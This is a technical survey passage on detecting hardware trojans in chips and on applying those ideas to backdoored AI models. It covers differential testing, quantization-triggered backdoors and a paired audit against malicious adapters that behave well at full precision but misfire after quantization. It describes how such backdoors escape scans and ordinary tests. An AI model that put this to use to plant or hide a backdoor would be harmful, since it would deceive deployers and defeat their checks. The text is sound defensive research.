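Scanning the source model and testing the deployed model with ordinary prompts can still miss a backdoor that needs both a transformation and an input trigger. The scan may find nothing because the backdoor is inactive in the source model, and ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. A detector that might reconstruct the trigger has to run on the deployed model, the version on which Neural Cleanse did worst.

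## Side-channel fingerprints and the problem of normal variation

A trojan that stays dormant through every test still takes up space on the chip. Its trigger has to monitor signals, so some of its gates may switch and draw current even while the payload is idle, and its connections slightly slow the wires they attach to. An engineer who measures power or timing can therefore detect a trojan without finding the input that activates it.

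Power use, timing and electromagnetic emission are side channels, which are measurable by-products of computation. Using them to detect trojans is difficult because transistors differ slightly even between clean chips of the same design from the same factory. Engineers call this process variation. Some of it affects a whole chip, some affects one area more than another, and some is random from one transistor to the next. When a chip draws more current than expected, the tester has to decide whether the cause is extra gates or process variation.

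### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed a way to decide. According to Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, they were the first to look for a trojan's contribution to a chip's power use. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a few chips from a batch, run random inputs through them and record how much power they draw over time.
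2. Take those same chips apart to confirm that they are clean. This destroys them, so the measurements have to come first.
3. Calculate from the measurements what a clean chip typically draws and how much clean chips differ from one another. The result is the batch's fingerprint.
4. Run the same inputs through the remaining chips and use a statistical test to check whether each one fits the fingerprint.

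In a talk also titled *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Rohatgi said the idea was borrowed from codebreaking, where attackers use side channels to work out a chip's secret key.

Each power reading combines the intended circuit's power use, measurement noise, process variation and, on an infected chip, the trojan's own power use. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise but not the process variation, which stays the same because the tester is measuring the same chip each time.

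The inspection and the statistical test guard against different attacks. Taking a few chips apart should reveal an attack that altered every chip in the batch. If only some chips were altered, the inspected ones may all be clean, and only the statistical test can find the altered ones.

### How a small trojan can stand out

In a hypothetical batch, chips draw 100 milliwatts (mW) on average, with a standard deviation of 5 mW. A trojan that adds 0.1 mW changes a chip's total power by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect from the total.

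But the tester has a series of readings over time, and process variation tends to move them together. A chip whose transistors use more power than average draws more at every moment. Suppose the readings at two moments each vary by 5 mW from chip to chip, but the difference between them varies by only 0.02 mW. If the trojan switches only at the second moment, it changes that difference by 0.1 mW, which is five times its usual variation.

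"Second reading minus first" is an example of a direction, a fixed recipe for combining many readings into one number. For any direction u, the tester can calculate how unusual a chip is:

z = u · (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the chip's list of readings, μ is the average list for clean chips, and σ is the spread of clean chips along the direction u. A trojan that changes the readings by t adds u · t / σ to the score, so even a tiny t can give a high score if σ is small enough and the trojan has some effect along u. Agrawal and colleagues used a standard technique, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, to find the directions in which clean chips vary most and least. The tester can then ignore the directions where process variation is large and look along those where clean chips barely differ.

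This works only if the tester has measured enough clean chips to know along which directions clean chips really vary little. If the tester measures ten chips and takes 1,000 readings from each, there will always be at least 991 independent directions along which the ten don't differ at all, because the sample is so small. An eleventh clean chip would look extremely abnormal along most of those directions.

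The 2007 evidence came entirely from simulations. Agrawal and colleagues reported that they could detect trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, say the simulated circuits performed RSA encryption and the trojans took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the circuit's area. Agrawal's team needed the projection because simple power comparisons did not find the trojans.

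Jin and Makris thought the method useful when the trojan was fairly large and process variation fairly low. They doubted that it would find small trojans in complicated chips, where delays could vary by up to 7.5% in either direction. Rohatgi also said that engineers would have to change how they design chips to find smaller trojans in those with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors.

### Measuring smaller parts of the chip

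A trojan that is tiny relative to a whole chip may be large relative to a single signal's path through it. So in 2008 Jin and Makris measured path delays, the times signals take to reach the chip's outputs. They simulated an encryption circuit with 163 test inputs and 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. They split these delays into 64 groups and reduced each group to three numbers, making each chip a point in each of 64 three-dimensional spaces. In each space they drew the smallest convex shape enclosing all the clean chips. They considered a chip suspect if it lay far outside the shape in any space.

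The method detected every simulated chip whose trojan altered an existing signal, even though these trojans took up only 0.13% of the circuit. It did less well on a trojan that only read a signal and counted, although that one was almost six times larger. Altering a signal puts an extra gate in its path, while reading it only adds a slight load. A trojan's effect on what is being measured therefore matters more for detection than its size.

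Jin and Makris used 990 simulated clean chips to draw their shapes. They acknowledged that their method needs more known-clean chips than the 2007 method. A customer is unlikely to buy and dismantle hundreds of real chips to test the rest.

Power can also be measured locally, because a chip receives it through many connection points that each mainly supply the circuits nearby. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe simulations in which Rad and colleagues measured nine points separately. When they plotted the readings from pairs of points against each other, clean chips fell inside an ellipse and altered ones outside it. Correcting the readings for each point's electrical response widened the gap between clean and altered chips.

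Another method in their survey adds up the charge a chip draws over many inputs, so that a trojan's small contribution grows large enough to detect. But a clean chip that draws more power than usual also builds up an excess, so the tester has to compare each chip with the clean chip that draws the most charge.

### Using one region to check another

In the invented batch, suppose the tester can choose inputs that keep most of the chip idle. Nearly all the activity is then in one region, which draws 1 mW with a spread of 0.05 mW. The spread is still 5% of the average, but the trojan's 0.1 mW is now twice the spread.

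That extra draw is visible but not conclusive. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean chips, or 230 in a batch of 10,000, would draw at least that much extra by chance.

In 2010 Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, proposed using another region of the same chip as the yardstick. Suppose a neighbouring region also normally draws 1 mW. The tester measures the current in both regions, which is proportional to power at a fixed voltage, and calculates what Du and colleagues call the slope:

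S = (I₁ − I₂) / I₁

On an average clean chip, the slope is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. On a clean chip whose transistors all draw 5% more, both regions draw 1.05 mW and the slope is still 0. With the trojan in the second region, the slope on the average chip becomes (1 − 1.1) / 1 = −0.1. On the chip that draws 5% more, the trojan also draws 5% more, so the slope is (1.05 − 1.155) / 1.05 = −0.1. The variation that affects the whole chip cancels out, and the trojan's effect remains.

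More generally, a region's current is roughly c × n, where n is the number of gates that switch and c depends on the individual chip. Dividing the difference between two regions' currents by the first region's current cancels c and leaves (n₁ − n₂) / n₁, which depends only on the design unless someone has added gates. Random differences between transistors largely average out when many gates switch, and 50 gates were enough in the team's simulations. Gradual differences across the chip do not cancel completely, but they tend to affect neighbouring regions similarly.

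To use the method, an engineer divides the design into regions and looks for inputs that keep one region busy and the others quiet. Du and colleagues suggested choosing among these inputs with a technique such as MERO, so that the tests also exercise the rare signals a trigger might use. The engineer then calculates the slope for every pair of regions, sums the squared differences from the slopes of a typical clean chip, and flags the chip if the total is too high.

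Du and colleagues simulated 500 clean copies of an arithmetic circuit and 500 copies with a trojan that took up less than 0.01% of the circuit's area. They let the voltage at which transistors switch on vary by up to 20%. The method caught 94.1% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the clean ones. On a digital filter, the figures were 93.4% and 2.3%.

Even a 0.9% false-alarm rate can be expensive when trojans are rare. If ten chips in a batch of 10,000 contained a trojan, a tester with these rates would flag about nine of them, along with 90 clean chips. The tester would then have to take apart about ten clean chips for every trojan found.

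The team also tested ten real FPGAs programmed with a processor, after putting a trojan in two of them that took up 0.08% of the area. The method identified both and traced the trojan to the processor's subtraction circuit. This is better evidence than a simulation, but ten chips are too few to measure an error rate. The team had also used the clean chips to set the test's limits, so their passing was expected.

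Self-referencing cancels much of the process variation, but the tester still needs clean chips or a simulation of a trusted design to know what the slopes should be and how much they normally vary.

### Detection without clean chips

Two studies from 2026 tried to detect trojans from electromagnetic emissions with no clean chip to compare against. Both looked for always-on trojans, which need no trigger.

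The tester holds a probe near the chip while the chip repeats the same encryption. Software cuts each recording into short windows and calculates which frequencies each window contains. It then maps the frequencies that stay steady across runs, sorts the points into clusters, and counts the clusters. The tester repeats the analysis with windows of different lengths. On a clean chip the count should change with the window length, because short and long windows pick out different parts of the chip's work. An always-on trojan emits constantly, which should keep the count steadier.

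*Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, January 2026) used 500 recordings to test one trojan that leaks an encryption key. The number of clusters varied with window length on the clean circuit, but was lower and steadier with the trojan, at around three for medium windows.

Their March study, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, used a key-leaking trojan based on the same Trust-Hub design and added a second trojan, a loop of 101 gates that oscillates constantly. This time the key-leaking trojan kept the count close to ten, the maximum the software allowed. The general pattern held when the researchers changed the maximum to eight or twelve. With the oscillating trojan, the count started high and fell as the windows grew longer.

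Similar trojans thus produced unusually few clusters in one study and unusually many in the other. Only the steadiness was common to both, and the oscillating trojan did not show it clearly. Someone testing an unknown chip would have trouble deciding which pattern to look for. Neither study reports how often the method would flag a clean chip, and both interpreted their results against a circuit known to be clean. The March experiments ran on one FPGA, so they could not show whether process variation would obscure the difference. Tahghigh and Salmani also warn that the readings depend on where the tester places the probe.

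### What a tester can measure in a model

A chip tester sees a circuit's internal activity only indirectly, through current, delay or radio emissions, whereas anyone with a model's files can read every weight and record every activation (the intermediate numbers the model calculates on its way to an answer). With a language model, they can also read the probability of each possible next word, not just the word it produces. Seo and colleagues' repair method relied on this kind of access.

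These measurements contain very little noise. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), two Nvidia graphics processors squared 10,000 copies of 0.01 and added the squares. The exact answer is 1. An A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 gave about 0.99999905, because the two processors group the additions differently. The results differ by less than one part in a million, whereas the chips in the invented batch differed by 5%.

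The processor's power use and running time are less promising. A backdoored model normally performs the same operations as a clean one, but on different numbers, so it should take about as much time and energy per word. A tester who can read those numbers directly also has little reason to infer them from power measurements.

Every copy of a model file is identical, so a test result for one copy holds for all the others that run in the same way, whereas a chip tester has to measure each chip separately. But a chip tester can use a batch of chips from one design to learn how much clean chips vary. Copies of one model don't vary, so a model tester has to compare the model with other models to learn what is normal.

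### Learning from many known models

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the nearest equivalent of a chip fingerprint in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They trained a simple classifier on networks labelled clean or backdoored to tell the two apart from their weights alone.

They first checked whether a backdoored network might have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. In one collection of image classifiers, average weight size was no better than chance at identifying backdoored networks. A classifier that used the size of each table of weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights contained some evidence of tampering, but not in the form the researchers had expected.

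Their full method chooses the 25 most informative tables and then the 1,000 most informative weights. If all the networks started from the same public model, it first subtracts that model's weights, leaving only what later training changed. The classifier then multiplies each chosen weight by a learned number and adds the results. This is a projection onto a direction, as in the 2007 chip method, but the direction comes from examples of both clean and backdoored networks.

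Huster and colleagues tested the method in the TrojAI programme's contests. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Contest round and task | Weight classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects in pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, recognising images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
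| 13, finding objects in pictures | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, controlling simulated agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, controlling simulated agents | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Except in round 13, these are strong results for a method that the team did not adapt to each round. The test models in round 13 had different triggers from the training models, among other differences, and the classifier was barely better than guessing. The best entry in that round searched for the trigger instead of relying on the weights.

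In a smaller experiment with more encouraging results, the team trained the classifier on networks with one kind of trigger and tested it on networks with another, and it scored between 0.83 and 1.00. The classifier can therefore work on a new kind of trigger, but a defender can't tell in advance whether it will.

How the networks were trained also affects what a tester should regard as normal. Two networks can compute the same function even if their neurons are in a different order, which puts almost every weight in a different place. Networks trained from scratch usually end up with different orders. On four collections of such networks, the basic method scored 0.44, 0.54, 0.71 and 1.00. Sorting the weights in each table by size, which removes the effect of the order, raised the lowest score to 0.87. Sorting made results worse for networks that started from a shared model, because their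 weights were already lined up and sorting discarded useful information.

The method also needs many known models, generally about 50 for each network design. In one contest, the team had only about 23 for each combination of task and design, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding more models brought the average score to 0.77. With so few examples and so many weights, the classifier can easily find accidental differences, like the tester with ten chips and 1,000 readings.

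A defender would also need backdoored models for the training set, and so would have to guess how a real attacker might work, whereas the 2007 chip method needs only clean examples. Producing dozens of realistic clean and backdoored versions of a language model with 8 billion weights would take far more computation than it does for a small image classifier. Larger models may also be harder to check. On the question-answering task in the contest with few examples, the classifier did worst on the most complex of the three language models. Huster and colleagues think that a model with spare capacity can hold a trigger without showing obvious signs of it.

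The study covered ordinary backdoors with a trigger in the input. It is an open question whether the same approach would work on a source model whose backdoor activates only after quantization, so a defender should not assume that the contest scores apply.

### Telling tampering from rounding

Engineers understand processor differences better than any other part of a model's normal variation. Rounding causes these differences, which are usually tiny, and a tester can measure them by running the same model on several machines. A service that gave scores far outside the measured range would probably be running a different model or different settings. Even small differences can help identify the system running a model. Möller and colleagues mention 2025 work by Zhang, Foerster and colleagues that used floating-point behaviour to fingerprint such systems.

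A limit on the size of the differences would catch a crude substitution but not every backdoor. Differences well within the normal range changed the answers of Chen and colleagues' compiled image classifiers. Möller and colleagues found that numerical differences between processors can act as a trigger, so that an altered image classifier labels a chosen picture correctly on one graphics processor and wrongly on another. A tester therefore needs to check both how far the scores moved and whether the final answer changed.

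Some backdoors lie partly or wholly in the hardware, which measurements of the model file do not cover. The *HAMLOCK* paper argues that the hardware part of its backdoor is small enough to pass for process variation, but the study did not run side-channel tests to confirm this. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put the whole backdoor in the accelerator, the chip that runs the model, and left the model file unaltered. Only tests that run the model on the actual hardware could show such a backdoor's effect, and they would need an input that triggers it.

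### What counts as normal for a model

Chip engineers know the sources of much of the variation in their chips. They know that random differences average out over many gates and that neighbouring regions tend to be similar. Self-referencing depends on both facts. A customer also knows to compare chips of the same design from the same factory.

Suppose a company quantizes a downloaded language model to 4 bits and finds that 3% of its answers change. To judge whether 3% is unusual, the company could compare the model with others of the same size, other versions of the same base model, or only versions quantized with the same program and calibration text. Each group may give a different normal range. The broadest group may vary so much that changes caused by a backdoor would fall within its range, while the narrowest may contain only two or three models. Researchers have not agreed on which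 group to use or which measurements to take.

The problem is worse for some transformations than for others. The normal range should be narrow for compilation and wider for quantization and pruning. Fine-tuning and merging are meant to change a model, so there may be no useful range for them.

Model testers can easily borrow chip engineers' statistics, but these will not be reliable until somebody has measured how clean models vary under the same transformation and settings. More precise instruments would help chip testers but do little for model testers, who can already read a model's numbers almost exactly. The idea behind self-referencing is more useful to them, because a comparison within one object removes much of the variation between objects. One layer of a model is a poor reference for another, because layers have different functions and no physical reason to vary together. The same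 model before its transformation is a much closer match, since it shares the deployed model's design, training and purpose.

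## Golden references and side-by-side comparison

A golden reference is a chip, design or model that the tester trusts to be clean. When a tester compares a deployed model with its source, the source is the golden reference. Chip engineers have long compared products with golden references, and one study measured how well the comparison works on real chips.

### Where chips get a golden reference

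A company that designed its own chip has the layout file it sent to the foundry. If it trusts its designers and their software, it can treat this file as correct and look for places where the manufactured chip differs from it. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues call this a common situation for organisations that design a whole chip but need someone else to make it.

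A company without a trustworthy layout needs a golden chip, which *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines as one known to meet its specification and contain no malicious changes. The surest way to know this is to take chips apart by polishing or etching away one layer at a time, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and working out the circuit from the pictures.

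Engineers can check chips from an untrusted foundry by removing their layers and imaging them. Vashistha and colleagues consider this the most effective check on such a foundry, but also slow and expensive. It can use up tens of chips or more, because engineers ruin many samples before they find the right way to remove the layers. The process destroys the chips it examines, so only the images and any earlier measurements can serve as the reference.

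Comparing images directly is quicker because it doesn't require recovering the circuit. Vashistha and colleagues thinned a smart-card chip from the back and imaged the layer that contains the transistors. They had no layout for the chip, so they used a slow, high-quality image as the golden reference and compared it with a fast, rough image that they had edited to imitate trojans. Scanning a chip 1.5 millimetres across took from 6 seconds to more than 265 hours, depending on the microscope's settings. The fastest settings produced images too poor to show the changes.

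### Forty changes in four chips

Puschner and colleagues compared layouts with real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) generations of manufacturing, where a smaller number means smaller transistors. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), team member Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips.

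Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the layout files instead. This did not affect the search, because his colleagues were only looking for places where the files and the chip differed. They did not know what he had changed or where.

Each altered file in the dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* contains ten changes. In four places, the file has a filler cell, which fills a gap and computes nothing, where the chip has a working cell. This imitates a foundry adding logic to empty space. In the other six, the file has a different working cell of the same size, as if the foundry had swapped one for another.

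The searchers milled and etched each chip from the back until they reached its lowest layer, then took several thousand microscope pictures. Software joined the pictures into a slightly distorted image, so they warped it to fit the layout before cutting out the individual cells.

To find added cells, a program looked for vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, wherever the layout showed filler. To find swapped cells, it compared each cell with another that had the same label and flagged any that looked too different. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

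| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. A false alarm takes much less work to check here than in a power test. At a minute each, an engineer could check all the false alarms from the 28 nm chip in six hours.

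### Why 28 nm was hardest

All three missed changes were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. One likely reason was poor image quality. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells at that size. The team hoped to detect such changes by using a clean room, a specialised microscope and better software.

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same pictures in 2026 to see whether the cells themselves were also part of the problem. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to remove most of the noise, then compared the positions of the vias in cells with different functions. On their scale, where 1 means two cells have identical patterns, the average was 0.50 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes.

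Five pairs of cells at 28 nm had identical patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nm and none at 65 nm. Most of these pairs were a gate and its inverse, which gives the opposite output. Sharper images of the vias would not help to distinguish such a pair.

Dorschel and colleagues' new detection method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the 2023 team had missed, and cut false alarms for swapped cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. At 65 nm, however, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the program misclassified bright blemishes as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the old and new methods together.

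Better analysis would therefore have caught the three missed changes. But the 2023 changes were at random positions, and a careful attacker would choose cells that look alike, so the score of 37 out of 40 is weak evidence of how well the comparison would work against such an attacker. Designers can avoid much of this problem by not using the lookalike cells. In a 28 nm processor design, Dorschel and colleagues found that excluding nine types of cell increased the chip's area by only 0.013%.

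### What the pictures leave out

Pictures of the lowest layer don't show changes to the wiring above it, such as a wire that a foundry might thin so that it wears out early. Vashistha and colleagues suggest looking for such changes with ageing tests or by measuring the chip's current.

Changes to a transistor's doping, the impurities that determine how it conducts, are also hard to see. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal them, though researchers had assumed that no microscope could. The team had to photograph the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, which can take 16 times as many pictures as photographing a layer of metal wiring.

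Even a perfect inspection covers only the chip that was inspected. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that a foundry could make a second set of masks and alter only part of a batch. They give the example of bank card chips, where a few altered cards might earn an attacker more than the extra masks cost.

If a foundry has altered 5% of a large batch, a customer who takes apart ten chips has about a 60% chance of seeing only clean ones (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, the customer would have to take apart 59. At 36 hours each, that is about three months of microscope time, and the customer still wouldn't know which of the remaining chips were safe.

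Ashok and colleagues instead measured the magnetic field above a working chip, which leaves its circuits intact. Their software grouped the measurements without being told which came from a clean circuit. The method worked when the trojan's trigger made up at least 0.5% of the logic, which is far more than a few swapped cells.

### What could be golden for a model

A model has no equivalent of a chip's layout, because nobody writes down in advance what its weights should be. The source model is the obvious substitute, but it is a golden reference only if the tester trusts its maker.

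A tester who does not trust the supplier can still use the source model's observed answers as a reference. They first test the source model as they would any other. If its answers are acceptable, they then check whether the deployed model's answers differ.

Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) credits the idea to McKeeman, who proposed in 1998 to find bugs by giving the same input to several programs that should agree. The paper applies a similar approach to image classifiers, searching for pictures that a model and its compressed copy label differently.

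For language models, a differential test could have five steps:

1. Choose the inputs before seeing any results. Include ordinary questions and the subjects where a planted behaviour would do most harm, such as dangerous requests or code.
2. Run the source model with a fixed prompt format, always taking the most probable next word so that chance doesn't create differences.
3. Run the deployed model on the same inputs, using the same file, software, settings and processor as the real service.
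4. Record which answers changed, what they changed to and how confident the source model was.
5. Put several clean models of similar design through the same conversion and count their changes in the same way.

The third step has to be exact because the earlier experiments showed that even the choice of calibration text can determine whether a backdoor activates. Dardini and colleagues likewise conclude that safety checks must include the final deployed configuration. The fifth step provides the baseline.

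### How much clean models change

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured such changes in two decision-making models on a test of about 31,000 questions. Converting the larger model, which has 27 billion weights, to a common 4-bit format changed 1,000 decisions, or 3.2%. Its accuracy did not measurably change, because 436 answers got worse and almost as many improved, for a net change of six questions.

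Comparing only the accuracy of the two versions would have missed nearly all of this. A backdoor that spoiled 100 answers could go unnoticed in the same way if the conversion happened to correct about 100 others. A tester should therefore count the answers that got worse without subtracting the ones that improved.

Some answers changed even without quantization. Running the 27-billion-weight model with different software changed about 155 decisions, or 0.5%, and processing the questions in batches of eight changed 130. These changes come from the rounding differences discussed earlier. The 8-bit versions of this model changed only 1.7 to 4 times as many decisions as switching software or batching did, so rounding differences make up a noticeable part of the apparent effect of mild compression.

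A tester should therefore run both versions with the same software and batch size where possible. If the real service uses different software from the source model's tests, that difference is worth measuring separately.

### When the total can't show a backdoor

Suppose a company asks 10,000 questions and finds that clean models change 3% of their answers after quantization, which is 300 answers. Even if every clean model had exactly this rate, the count would vary with the choice of questions. The standard deviation of the rate is

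√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0017

or 0.17 percentage points, which corresponds to about 17 answers.

A backdoor that changes another 0.2% of answers would raise the expected total from 300 to 320, which is 1.2 standard deviations above the expected total for a clean model. About one clean model in eight would reach 320 by chance, so the company can't tell from the total whether the model has a backdoor.

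More questions would help up to a point. With about 65,000, the same 0.2% would be three standard deviations. But real clean models vary. If some change 2.5% of their answers and others 3.5%, an extra 0.2% won't stand out, no matter how many questions are used.

The kind of change may still reveal the backdoor. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 questions are harmful requests, and quantization normally makes a clean model comply with three that it used to refuse. If the backdoor's 20 extra changes are all from refusal to compliance, the company will see about 23 such changes instead of three, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

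The baseline for each kind of change has to come from clean models put through the same conversion, because quantization and pruning can weaken their refusals too. The company should also choose its categories in advance. If it sorts the changed answers in 100 ways and investigates any result that would occur by chance 1% of the time, it should expect about one false alarm for every clean model. Repeating the test with new questions would usually show whether an unexpected result was real.

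Another clue is how sure the source model was of the answers that quantization changed. If it was sure of many of them, something other than ordinary rounding may be responsible. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression mostly changes answers where the model's top two choices were nearly tied. Wrong answers were at least twice as likely to change as right ones, because models tend to be less sure of them. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes similar results from other researchers, including some for individual words in a longer text.

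A difference between the original and converted models may only reflect a bad conversion. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested image classifiers under several ordinary 8-bit conversions. When a conversion preserved accuracy, the gap between the scores of a classifier's top two choices predicted which answers would change, but it did not when the conversion damaged the model. A tester should check for a general loss of quality before suspecting an attacker.

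A tester should compare the models' probabilities as well as their answers where possible. If quantization raises the probability of "comply" from 5% to 45% on many harmful requests, the final answers may not change, but the shift is a warning. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of 19 language models found that the share of changed answers was close to the average difference between the two versions' probabilities. The probabilities could therefore reveal a shift with fewer questions, though nobody seems to have tested this on planted backdoors.

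### Checking an adapter before and after quantization

The best test of this approach against a planted backdoor comes from a November 2026 study, *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. The attack adds a malicious adapter to an otherwise sound model. The adapter behaves well at full precision but makes wrong decisions chosen by the attacker once the user quantizes the main model.

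The study covered three tasks: deciding whether content is safe, judging the mood of financial news and choosing which software function to call. At full precision, the malicious adapters produced the attacker's chosen mistake at most 1.3 percentage points more often than clean ones. On quantized models, they produced that mistake in 48 to 100% of the targeted cases. Several summary measures of their weights also nearly matched those of clean adapters, so a simple inspection of the file would not have distinguished them.

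The proposed defence is a paired audit. The tester prepares questions with known correct answers and groups them by answer, so that "safe" and "unsafe" content form separate groups. The same adapter then answers every question twice, once attached to the full-precision model and once attached to the quantized model that the company plans to use. For each group, the tester calculates

H = (answers that were right before and wrong after) / (questions in the group)

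and rejects the adapter if H exceeds a set limit in any group. Corrections elsewhere can't make up for new mistakes, and an unreadable answer counts as wrong. The tester doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, and the answer key means that the source model's answers don't have to be taken on trust.

The researchers tested the audit with five quantizers on each of three tasks, running it 100 times for each of the 15 combinations, with 60 questions in each group. The audit rejected the malicious adapter every time in 14 combinations and 99 times in the other. It rejected the clean adapter four times in one combination, once in another, and never in the remaining 13.

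These results are excellent, but they come from only three malicious adapters and three clean ones. The 100 repetitions show that the result did not depend much on which questions the tester drew, but they don't show how well the audit would work on other adapters.

The audit's limits were also loose. For content safety, it allowed new mistakes on up to 12.5% of a group, so eight mistakes out of 60 were enough to reject an adapter. For the other two tasks, the limit was 50%, so rejection required 31 mistakes. When the researchers changed the quantizers' settings, some malicious adapters made the chosen mistake in only 33 to 46% of targeted cases on those two tasks, so an audit with a 50% limit could well have passed them.

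Lowering the limit for every quantizer might reject too many clean adapters. On the financial task, one quantizer cut the clean adapter's score from 96 to 79, and this was the combination with four wrongful rejections. A separate limit for each quantizer, based on how clean adapters behave with it, would make more sense. The researchers also recommend repeating the audit whenever the deployment settings change.

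The audit suits these tasks because each question has a short list of acceptable answers. If an assistant wrote free text, a person or another model would have to judge whether its answers had become worse. The malicious adapters were also triggered by whole classes of ordinary input, such as negative financial news, so a balanced set of questions was sure to include some of these triggers, though it might not include a secret phrase.

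A company that rejects an adapter may be able to repair it. Training the malicious adapters further on the quantized model, with up to 256 trusted examples, reduced the attacker's chosen mistakes to an average of 6% of targeted cases or less. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapters' weights left the rate between 68% and 99%.

### One inspection for every copy

Model testers can share their work much more easily than chip testers can. A customer who takes apart 59 chips learns about one batch from one foundry and has to start again with the next delivery. One thorough inspection of a model file covers every identical copy, and a program can quickly confirm that a user has the same file.

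Users of a popular file can share test results, so it is reasonable to spend far more on testing it than any single user could afford. If 10,000 people plan to run the same 4-bit file, one organisation could run a million prompts through it, compare the outputs with the source model's and publish the results for all of them.

The saving disappears when users convert the model themselves with different settings, and it shrinks when they run the same file with different software or on different processors. A published test result is therefore most useful if it identifies the exact file and how the testers ran it, so that users can do the same.

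## Removing the room in which a trojan can hide

The methods so far try to find a trojan or notice its effects. A defender can also make a trojan harder to fit in. An attacker who wants to add gates to a chip needs free area for them and free routes for their wires. An attacker who relies on quantization needs room to change a model's weights without changing the values they round to. A defender can take this room away without knowing what the trojan looks like.

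### Filling a chip's empty area

The software that lays out a chip leaves gaps between the cells, partly because the wires need space. Designers usually close the gaps with filler cells, which also keep the chip's layers continuous. An attacker at the foundry can replace filler cells with working gates without disturbing the circuit.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with working gates and connect them into an extra circuit that tests itself. After manufacture, this circuit runs a fixed series of patterns through its gates and condenses the outputs into a short number, called a signature. If an attacker removed some of the gates to make room for a trojan, the signature should differ from the one the designer expects from an intact circuit. The tester then only has to confirm that known gates are present, which is much easier than looking for unknown ones.

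This protects only the area that was empty. It would not stop the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues studied, because a swap needs no extra space.

Designers can also make a circuit harder to understand. Logic locking adds gates that let the chip work properly only after its owner loads a secret key. A foundry employee without the key has more trouble working out what each part of the circuit does, and therefore where to attach a trojan.

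### The 7 nm contest

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami et al., 2025) describes a contest that tested how much protection a tighter layout gives. Fourteen teams registered, and four teams with 23 designers in total qualified. Three attackers then tried to add trojans to the defenders' layouts. The designs were six cryptographic circuits in a 7 nm process that universities use for research, and nobody manufactured the chips.

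The rules banned filler and spare cells because an attacker can easily remove them, so the defenders had to fill the space with the working circuit itself. All four teams shrank the chip's outline and moved cells so that the remaining gaps were small and scattered. Three teams also added buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged. One of the three also added locking gates and sent some wires on detours to use up free routes. Each layout still had to compute the same function, run at the required speed and obey every manufacturing rule. The teams submitted 247 valid layouts and about as many invalid ones.

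The organisers counted a gap as exploitable if it had at least 20 adjoining free places. The emptiest of the six designs started 53% full, and the winning team removed every exploitable gap from it. The attackers still inserted an information-leaking trojan into that layout without breaking a manufacturing rule. Their two gentler methods failed, but the third succeeded by first recovering space from parts the circuit did not strictly need. No team filled any design completely, and the fullest layout reached about 95%.

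The attackers had 36 trojans, six for each design, and each added less than 0.5% to the cell count. Their most aggressive method fitted every trojan into every final layout, but usually caused rule violations that would have prevented manufacture or made the chip unreliable. Against the three best teams, only one of 108 attempts was free of violations.

After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and raised that number to 18. They also tried repairing some of the remaining violations by hand, and estimated that such repairs would make about 84% of attempts fully successful, compared with the about 45% it would have been with the original methods. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to think that trojans no longer fit once a layout is full enough.

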